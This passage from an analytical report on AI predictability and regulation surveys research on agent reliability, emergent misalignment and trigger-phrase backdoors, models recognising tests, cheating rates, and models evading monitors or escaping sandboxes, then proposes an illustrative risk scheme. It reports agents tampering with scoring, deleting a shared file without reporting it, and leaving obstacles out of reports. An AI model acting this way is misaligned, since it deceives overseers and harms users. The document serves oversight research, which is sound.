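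Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but gives three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

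The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. The same post quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, a developer would not have known which capabilities to prepare for.

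Kaplan's second objection is that companies could raise a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this but might miss a subtler trick.

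Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry, because a company that abandoned the limit could then use its saved-up improvements to advance very quickly.

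Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm. In Ivanov's data, capability among open models with the same perplexity still rose by 6.9 index points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. If that also holds for the leading companies, a fixed limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Pachocki also accepts that the measure leaves out advances after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan would track the measure alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

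Assessors should score a model's predictability by comparing forecasts with what the finished model can do, not by whether its developer forecast the loss correctly. A limit on perplexity could lower that score because, if companies respond as Kaplan expects, more of each model's ability will come from post-training, where forecasting methods are newer.

### Who can foresee what

A new model's developer is best placed to predict its capabilities. Using smaller models built the same way, its staff can forecast loss across a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, and scores on some established tests to within a few points. Everyone else can extend public trends, which has worked well over a few months and poorly over a year or more. Neither group can reliably foresee a particular new skill, and no forecast exists for a skill that nobody has imagined.

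Giving outsiders access to a company does not fully close the gap. METR saw confidential evidence for its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. A regulator who reads the published version therefore knows METR's estimate but cannot check most of what supports it.

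A regulator could measure a developer's foresight without seeing its training recipe. Before training begins, the developer would submit its estimate of the probability that the model will pass each of 20 tests chosen by someone else. If the model passes 12, a forecast of 60% for every test would have a Brier score of 0.24. If the developer's forecasts score 0.08, its capability foresight is 1 − 0.08/0.24, or about 0.67. That figure would stay the same even if users later found three dangerous skills that the tests didn't cover, so the regulator should publish the number of such discoveries next to it.

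## How consistent and foreseeable current models' behaviour is

A developer can correctly forecast that a new model will be able to repair software without knowing whether it will repair the same fault twice in a row, or whether anyone can predict which repairs will fail. Researchers can find out once the model exists by running it many times on the same tasks. Their results up to mid-2026 show that models' accuracy improved much faster than their consistency.

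### Five runs of the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released since early 2024. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, which can use tools and take actions as well as write text, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require skills such as browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

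Every model attempted every task five times. Outcome consistency measures whether these runs agree:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent passed task t. If the agent passes a task in four of five runs, p̂ₜ is 0.8 and the task contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With five runs, only three values are possible:

| Runs passed | Contribution to consistency |
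|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

A task that the agent always fails counts as fully consistent, because the formula doesn't measure whether the result is good. Suppose two agents each pass 80% of their runs. One always passes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other passes each task in four runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. The first agent's owner can give the two tasks it fails to a person, while the second agent's owner has to check every result.

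An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%), but it will succeed in all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A demonstration that allows several attempts can therefore make an agent look much better than it will to a customer who needs it to work every day.

Consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem. True consistency may be slightly lower than the published figures, because five runs are too few to fully show how erratic an agent is. An agent that has a 50% chance of passing each task should score zero, but it will sometimes pass or fail all five runs by luck, and its average score is 0.2.

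The test settings make it harder to compare old and new models. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words where they could, leaving only small effects such as rounding differences on busy servers. Reasoning models do not allow this, so they ran with their usual randomness. That may have hidden some of their improvement over earlier models, although they were still generally more reliable.

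Agents also varied in how they reached a result. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The cost of a run also varied widely on GAIA.

In real use, tasks also change slightly from day to day. To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Most models coped well when tools failed at random or data arrived in a different format. They differed much more in how well they handled new wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Failures caused by new wording are harder to foresee than those caused by broken tools, because users have little reason to expect a synonym to cause trouble.

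### What agents know about their own failures

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean calibrated confidence. After finishing a task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded, and the researchers compare these ratings with the results. In the terms used earlier, this is failure foresight, with the model forecasting its own failures. The definition comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers want a system to recognise its own limits and switch to a safe mode or call for help.

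An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that passes 90% of its tasks and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its ratings don't help the user decide which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.

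The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent that seldom fails can score well just by always reporting high confidence. The published score can therefore rise as agents become more accurate, even if nobody gets better at telling which tasks they will fail.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Users can trust a model's average confidence more than in 2024, but on open-ended tasks they still cannot rely on its confidence ratings to identify errors. The model also gives its rating after finishing the task, so a low rating can prompt someone to check a refund, for example, but cannot stop the agent from issuing one.

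### Why severity stays out of the overall score

For safety, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for broken rules in the airline tasks, such as changing a booking without permission or charging the wrong amount. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

S = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99. Averaging that with three scores of 0.80 would raise the overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The proposed alternative is to treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

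The safety score still combines likelihood and severity. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). Rabanser and colleagues credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, but Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep probability and damage separate. A reader can tell the two agents apart only by looking at the separate figures for how often each broke a rule and how badly.

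| Measure | Change in models up to mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Rule violations | Clearly fewer, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common |
| Robustness to new wording | Modest improvement in the newest models |
| Robustness to faults and changed formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Outcome consistency | Little improvement |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |

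Rabanser and colleagues think the gains in calibration and safety suggest that developers trained for them. If so, consistency might also improve once developers aim for it. The results cover only two sets of tasks, and newer models have since replaced all 15 models tested. The weak trend over two years is better evidence about today's models than any single score, but it cannot rule out a recent jump.

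### Consistent errors and random errors

Knowing that an agent fails one run in five does not tell its owner whether it makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into a part that repeats and a part that varies:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two models estimate the weight of a 100 kg parcel. Model A answers 109 kg half the time and 111 kg the other half. Model B answers 91 kg half the time and 111 kg the other half. Each is wrong by 9 kg or 11 kg, so both have an average squared error of (81 + 121)/2 = 101.

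| | Average answer | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 110 kg | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| Model B | 101 kg | 1 | 100 | 101 | 99% |

Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of total error "error-incoherence". Model A's answers are consistently about 10 kg too high, so its owner can correct them by subtracting 10 kg. Model B's answers vary widely, so its owner can ask several times and take the average. Averaging four answers cuts B's variance to 25 and its error to 26, but leaves A's error just above 100. Averaging works for estimates and exam questions, but seldom for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deletions can't be averaged after they are taken.

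For multiple-choice questions, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to switch between answers. The researchers used a version of the formula adapted to probabilities and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI system would respond to situations such as being disconnected.

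The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This could be because hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short runs of the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but errors in the long runs were much less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning does not seem harmful in itself. An unusually long run may be a sign that the model is behaving erratically, and a monitor could watch for such runs.

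Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. As size increased, the remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Small networks were also trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

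Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes further than their results. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objected that the paper overstates its case, since larger models were more coherent in most of the experiments. The paper also measures incoherence as variance's share of a model's error, which can rise even as the model becomes steadier. For example, if squared bias falls from 60 to 5 and variance from 40 to 15, variance's share rises from 40% to 75%.

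A model's behaviour can vary even when its aim is fixed. A coding agent that deliberately broke a different part of a program each time would have high variance, just as a strong chess player's moves can be hard to predict even when the result is easy to predict. Hägele and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks whose scoring matches what people want. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that bias will dominate, because a more capable model gets better at earning the reward.

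Newer models have replaced all those in the study. Rabanser and colleagues give some support to the finding that size does not guarantee consistency, which they saw in models released up to 2026. The forecast about industrial accidents has no similar support yet.

### How training in one area affects others

Even a perfectly consistent model can surprise its developer if training for one purpose changes how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not mention them. The examples contained nothing about people, politics or ethics, but afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original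 model never did.

The effect seemed to depend on the apparent intention behind the code. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the same training did not make the model broadly hostile. Another version, trained to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase, gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it. A tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

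Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results very surprising. This was a failure of scenario knowledge, because hardly anyone would have thought to test a coding model's opinion of dictators. Developers can now test for the effect, and OpenAI researchers reported later in 2025 that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to reverse it.

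Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic described experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to almost zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

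Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over, and Lindsey wrote that training often doesn't. Given these findings and Betley's result, an assessor can't assume either that trained behaviour will spread to other contexts or that it will stay within the ones the developer intended. A good score on tasks that resemble the training is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on other tasks.

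### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers may test a model in a million conversations and then release it to users who have billions of conversations with it. If the model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 10 million, the test has only about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of including at least one case, but a billion conversations would include about 100.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can calculate how likely it was to give a harmful one. They calculate this for each query in a small test and take the highest probability, p. As the number of queries n grows, riskier ones eventually appear and p rises in a regular way, with −ln p falling roughly as a power of n.

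Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The tenfold increase has multiplied −ln p by two-thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extending the trend gives:

| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
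| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who looked only at the model's 1,000 actual answers would probably have found them all harmless. Jones and colleagues forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and 86% of their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish a remote danger from one that will appear in the first week, but too rough to show that a model meets a precise limit. The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful if criminals keep adjusting their requests until one works.

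OpenAI has tried predicting more common misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an existing model, removed everything after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A separate model counted the replies that broke a rule. After release, the researchers made the same count in real traffic and compared it with the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, and the main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

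The simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so anyone who knew which ones were common would do well. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was at least as accurate on average. The simulation was more useful for spotting changes. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, it beat that simple forecast in 8 cases out of 11. For banned content, it also correctly predicted the direction of large changes in 12 cases out of 13, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts.

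The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real software, and calculated that a perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. They also note that the method will usually miss a catastrophe that happens less than once in the number of conversations they can simulate.

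### Models that recognise tests

All these forecasts depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as tests or real use. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

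A model may be able to spot a test when asked without thinking about it while working. "Metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone is overseeing or grading it, occurred in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% of tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) and 76% of tests for cheating. The rate in the simulation was 0.08%, so using real conversations avoids much of the problem, at least for chat.

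*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of tests has already influenced alignment test results.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models working on long tasks all made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real use when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, that models behave better when they know someone is watching. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results considerably, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them worse.

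A model can therefore look more dangerous than it is if it misreads a test, or safer if it reads the test correctly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports an example of a model looking safer, based on some quick experiments. In one environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted opportunity to cheat in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Because the sentence revealed both that the environment was a test and what it measured, the fall for Fable 5.2 fits what Hsu and Arnesen found.

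The error can go either way, so assessors cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every test result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. Its methods include simulated deployment. It discusses models' awareness of tests together with external validity, meaning whether a test result holds outside the test.

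Monitoring after release remains necessary because tests can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods revealed new failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks instead of single actions.

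### What a cheating rate can predict

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the results of its own safety tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for 20 models. The scenarios cover 11 software environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

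| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of this table, but the lowest rates are less certain because they may depend on only a few cases. For example, if each scenario had four variants, a model would make 500 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean it cheated in four. A model's developer is also a poor predictor of its behaviour, since the rates for two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight.

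A cheating rate estimates the likelihood of cheating in a given set of tasks, but doesn't show whether anyone can predict when it will happen. Suppose two models both cheat in 8% of runs over 25 scenarios. The first cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, while the second always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23, which also averages 8% (2 ÷ 25). Someone who has seen the results can predict every act of cheating by the second model in those scenarios, but can only predict an 8% chance of cheating in any run of the first.

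In a new scenario, the steady model becomes the easier one to predict. Over 1,000 runs, it will probably cheat about 80 times, and its owner can plan for that. Unless its cheating also depends on some feature of the new scenario, the patchy model will cheat either 1,000 times or not at all. To predict which, its owner has to work out what the two bad scenarios have in common.

Claude Fable 5.2 seems closer to the patchy model. On an unfinished benchmark that peralice and colleagues ran, it rarely cheated in most environments but often cheated in two, for an average of about 10%. The figures for this model are 4.1% on Gray Swan's tests, about 10% on peralice's benchmark, and either 34% or 7% in a single environment, depending on one sentence in the instructions. These figures may all be correct, but someone who knew only one of them would have forecast the others badly.

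The title of Cawley's (2026) article about the tracker, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states a common inference from such tests to higher-stakes settings. The inference is plausible, since Betley and colleagues showed that bad behaviour can spread from coding to unrelated conversations. But a model might take more care when more is at stake, or cheat more because the reward is larger. Tests that vary only the stakes could settle the question for a particular model.

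Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. If the model, its instructions or its tools change, the old evidence may no longer apply and the affected parts need new tests. By that standard, an 8% cheating rate measured in 25 scenarios on one version of an agent applies only to those scenarios and that version.

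Assessors can check whether a rate holds in other scenarios by using it to make forecasts. They could measure cheating in 15 scenarios, forecast the rate in each of ten others, and then run those ten. If the forecasts are consistently within a few percentage points, the rate is evidence of predictability for similar tasks. The ten scenarios should differ from the 15 in the ways that real use will, including the tools, the wording and the stakes. Assessors should also check whether the forecasts are more accurate than guessing the average rate for every scenario.

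## Where current models would fall on the two axes

A regulator who sets duties for a new model has to work with whatever developers and testers have published. The scheme below, including the boundaries between its levels, is invented to illustrate how that might work, and no developer or regulator uses it. It covers one hazard, a model taking unauthorised actions on computers. Help with weapons would need a separate classification, because a person can use a dangerous answer to cause harm even if the model has no access to other systems.

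### An illustrative scheme

Severity depends on what the model can do and on what its deployment permits. Each has four levels:

| Level | Capability | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails to attack practice systems that contain planted flaws | Can only send text to a person |
| 2 | Succeeds on practice systems, but cannot automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target | Can change a separate copy of the work; nothing takes effect until a person approves it |
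| 3 | Can automate such an attack (OpenAI's "High") | Can change live systems or spend money without approval, but a technical limit keeps the total possible loss below $1 million |
| 4 | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without help (OpenAI's "Critical") | Has no such limit, or can affect systems whose failure could injure people |

Severity normally equals the permission level, since even a crude program can delete a company's backups if it has access to them. Capability matters when a model might get past its limits. If a model can run code and has capability level 3 or 4, assessors may rely on the permission level only after an independent test has shown that the limits hold against a model that capable. Without that test, severity is the higher of the permission and capability levels. The $1 million limit covers all copies of the model together, because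 they have the same flaws.

Unpredictability also has four levels, with 4 the worst. Assessors could set it by any of three measures, and a figure exactly on a boundary gets the worse level:

| Level | Forecast error | Run-to-run consistency | Rule-breaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 2 times | Above 0.9 | Below 1% |
| 2 | 2–5 times | 0.75–0.9 | 1–5% |
| 3 | 5–10 times | 0.5–0.75 | 5–20% |
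| 4 | Above 10 times, or no evidence | Below 0.5, or no evidence | Above 20%, or no evidence |

Forecast error is the largest factor by which a forecast rule-breaking rate differs from the rate in later tests or use. Run-to-run consistency takes the formula from Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents and applies it instead to whether repeated runs of a task agree in keeping or breaking the rules. The rule-breaking rate comes from tests by someone other than the developer. It measures propensity, not predictability, but a regulator would be tempted to use it because testers publish it more often than the other two measures.

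Numerical boundaries let two assessors with the same evidence assign the same level, but developers' own thresholds often lack them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's latest system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model had not reached the company's second biological threshold, but complains that readers cannot tell what score would have reached it.

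Each pair of scores leads to a duty:

| | Unpredictability 1–2 | Unpredictability 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1–2 | Keep records and check a sample | Monitor every run that uses tools; stop and reassess after any unauthorised action |
| Severity 3–4 | Monitor every run; add limits that work however the model behaves | The same, with a small first release and a stop after any unauthorised action |

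### Placing four models

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). That rating is capability level 4 by definition. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports independent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One test used a practice company network that had no deliberately planted way in and whose design had passed a security review. With its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra completed an attack on this network.

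Claude Fable 5.2 is harder to place because none of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz wrote that an earlier Mythos could find flaws and combine them into complete attacks essentially on its own. Fable 5.2 is therefore likely to be at Level 4, but this is inferred from an outsider's opinion of an older version.

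The open-weight example is Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Articles about Gray Swan's cheating tests give only a rough idea of how such models did. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open models from Moonshot, Nvidia and Z.ai among the worst, though better than Grok 4.7's 50.9%.

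| Model | Capability level | Rule-breaking rate in Gray Swan's tests | Unpredictability by that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably 4 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Missing | 8.0% | 3 |
| Kimi | Missing | Missing (among the highest) | 4 |

"Missing" means that a search found no published figure, though one may exist. A missing capability figure counts as level 4 until someone supplies a test result, much as the US military records a high risk when contractors leave the most demanding safety work unfinished. This rule may be too harsh on Kimi. In July, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a common view that open models were three to six months behind the OpenAI models that had just broken into another company's systems. If so, the best open models would match those models between October 2026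 and January 2027, which suggests a high level for Kimi but does not establish it.

With these ratings, the four models do not differ in severity. All four would score 3 if a company used each as an unattended agent with a tested spending limit, and 4 without a tested limit. Any difference in their duties has to come from the unpredictability score, which depends on how assessors measure unpredictability.

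### How the measure changes the order

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rule-breaking rate, followed by Fable, Neon and Kimi. Astra also did better than Neon in Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse. Each attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success with Astra and 5.7% with Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%.

No consistency figures turned up for any of the four models, but the cheating rates do set a lower limit. Consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is now the share of runs that break the rules. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so a model with an overall rate r must have

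consistency ≥ (2r − 1)²

The lower limit applies when the model is equally likely to cheat on every task. The upper limit is always 1, and applies when the model either always or never cheats on any given task.

| Model | Possible consistency | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.97–1 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.84–1 | 1 or 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 0.71–1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Kimi | Missing | 4 |

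The order of the first three could therefore reverse. If Neon always cheats in some scenarios and never in the others, like the patchy model in the previous section, its consistency is 1, at least as high as Astra's. Gray Swan's repeated runs of each scenario could show whether it does.

Ranking the models by forecast error gives a third order. No forecast of rule-breaking turned up for any of the four, so strictly they are all level 4. Fable has a rough substitute, because several people have measured how often it cheats. Someone who used Gray Swan's 4.1% as a forecast for the environment where peralice measured 34% would have been wrong by a factor of about eight. An error of that size is level 3, which would make Fable the most predictable of the four simply because more evidence about it is public.

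The low rates may also be misleading if the models recognised the tests. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings. An assessor who refused to count any rate until the developer had measured the effect of test awareness would put all four models at level 4.

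### One model in three deployments

Suppose three companies use GPT-6.2 Astra. The first offers it as a chat assistant with no tools. The second has it write code in an isolated copy of a program, and an engineer reviews each change. The third lets 1,000 copies buy supplies without supervision, each with $500 to spend.

| Deployment | Permission level | Severity if tests show that the limits hold | Severity without such tests |
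|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewed coding assistant | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unattended buyer | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The chat assistant stays at 1 because it cannot run anything. The coding assistant's severity depends on whether it could escape its isolated workspace, and Astra escaped a well-protected browser in OpenAI's own assessments. The engineer's review is another barrier, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so the engineer needs to read the code as well as the model's account of it.

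Together, the buyers could lose up to $500,000, which is within the limit for level 3. The company could reduce this maximum loss without changing the model. If each copy could spend at most $20 an hour and a monitor raised the alarm within 30 minutes, the loss before the alarm would be at most $10,000 (1,000 × $20 × 0.5). OpenAI's new monitoring aims for that speed, according to Constantin. But the monitor might miss the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage, and OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better at evading some monitors than its predecessor. If the monitor failed, a spending limit built into the payment system would still restrict how much each copy could spend per hour.

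The evidence on unpredictability also differs between the three. Gray Swan's tests use software environments, so the 0.8% rate is most relevant to the coding assistant. For the buyers, the closest evidence is OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. That finding only compares Astra with an older model and gives no rate, so the buyers get a 4. The chat assistant also gets a 4 until someone measures its conduct in conversation, although its duty is light because it uses no tools.

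### Should assessors classify the model or the deployment?

In these examples, the same model ranges from severity 1 to severity 4, while four different models in one deployment all get the same severity. Duties should therefore depend mainly on the deployment. The US military categorises software similarly, giving identical code closer scrutiny when it controls more. Anthropic's two versions of one model are another example. Mythos has weaker safeguards, so Anthropic provides it only to vetted organisations.

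However, classifying every deployment from scratch would be impractical, and most customers could not test a frontier model's ability to attack software. The developer or a public institute can test the model once and publish its capability level and the evidence on rule-breaking. Each customer would then need to establish only what permissions the model has and whether the limits on it hold.

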